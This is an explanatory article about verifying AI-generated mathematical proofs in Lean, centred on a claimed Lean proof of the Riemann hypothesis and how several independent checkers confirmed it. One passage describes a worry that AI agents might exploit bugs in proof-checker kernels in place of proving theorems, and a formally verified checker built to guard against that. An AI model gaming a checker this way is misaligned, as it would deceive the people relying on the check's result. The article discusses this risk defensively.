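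Sometimes the statement in the code is correct but isn't the one in the paper. About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

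What a formal statement means also depends on the definitions it uses. Experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of the library. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that mattered were in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong entry in the classification's list of groups would probably have made the theorem false, but it is much weaker than the certainty people associate with Lean.

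The axioms are easier to inspect. A user can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part, and either will appear in the list from step 4. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and turned up a small burst of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen any agent do so unless somebody had asked it to, but in July he began the work that led to con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

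That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is sound. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) offers similar reassurance about Lean's logic. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that set theory translates into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that this logic translates back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts the usual foundations therefore has little reason to doubt Lean's. The formal proof of Hales's Kepler theorem took about 20 years of human work, whereas Claude needed 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem.

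### Seventeen million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This claim was different because its author was a serious number theorist and had published machine-checkable code instead of a paper.

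Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted his results as they came in. By the evening, universal time, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, could report the following:

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every file |
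| 19:05 | Nanoda, an independent checker, accepts the exported proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts it after just over three minutes |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean, another independent checker, accepts every file |

The list of axioms contained only the three standard ones. Two older versions of the checkers had given no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. Someone hoping the proof would fail could have mistaken this for a rejection. Another checker hit its step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised it.

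The statement was unusually easy to inspect, because Mathlib already had a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, and the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved. By the time the communities certified the proof on 21 November, dozens of people had compiled it.

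The release also proved related theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Three of the theorem statements were written for the release instead of taken from the library, so people had to read them afresh. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros off the critical line. A less careful author could have written "at least" instead of "greater than" and stated something false.

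Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and so did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, who finished his on 21 November. Claude therefore helped to check its own work, but the kernel's result doesn't depend on who starts the program. Both men published their logs, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the fastest check in a few minutes, without having to trust Claude, Anthropic or number theorists.

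The remaining objections were mostly about understanding. Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the compact edition passed six checkers the next day.

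The shorter version is still in code. Rubinstein had several AI models help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 assumptions, none of which the guide fully proves. The Lean code proves what is needed, but a person can't yet follow the whole argument in the guide. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, also with Claude, that lists the steps it accepts without proof.

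That week a Lean check gave an equally firm result for a human proof, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft. McBurnett reports that about 90 people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument assumed what it set out to prove, because one step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People who had expected or hoped that the human proof would be sound and the machine's would be nonsense now had the same kind of evidence about both.

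What people believe about a proof's author still affects whether anyone checks it, as Buzzard's first reaction to the email about Fermat illustrates. If the Riemann proof had not had a known number theorist's name on it, finding someone to lend a large computer to check it might have taken longer.

### Which questions this settles

Refereeing and formal checking answer different parts of the four questions people ask about an AI result.

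| Question | First Proof's second batch | A Lean check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Probably, in the opinion of two or three experts | Yes, once people have confirmed the statement, definitions and axioms |
| Did the machine do it alone? | Yes, because the organisers ran the systems | No answer |
| Does it matter? | Referees' comments on novelty | No answer |
| What should we expect next? | A success rate for four systems on ten problems | No answer |

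First Proof's findings on autonomy come from how the organisers ran the test, and refereeing alone couldn't have provided them. A Lean file doesn't record who thought of what. Most of what outsiders know about Alpöge's share of the Riemann proof comes from Alpöge. A full log of the prompts and replies would be better evidence, and First Proof required one from every system.

Both methods leave a result's importance to judgement. The referees could say that a solution to Problem 5 was new to them, but not whether anyone would use it. The first evidence that the Riemann proof would be used came within ten days. According to McBurnett, Axiom had by then extended the proof's method to a wider form of the hypothesis, assuming three published theorems that it had not formalised.

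First Proof includes a count of failures, which a proof alone can't provide, so it is the better basis for a forecast, though only a short-term one. Its grades cover systems that were publicly available at the end of May, and four months after the grades appeared, an unreleased OpenAI model had results on 372 open problems.
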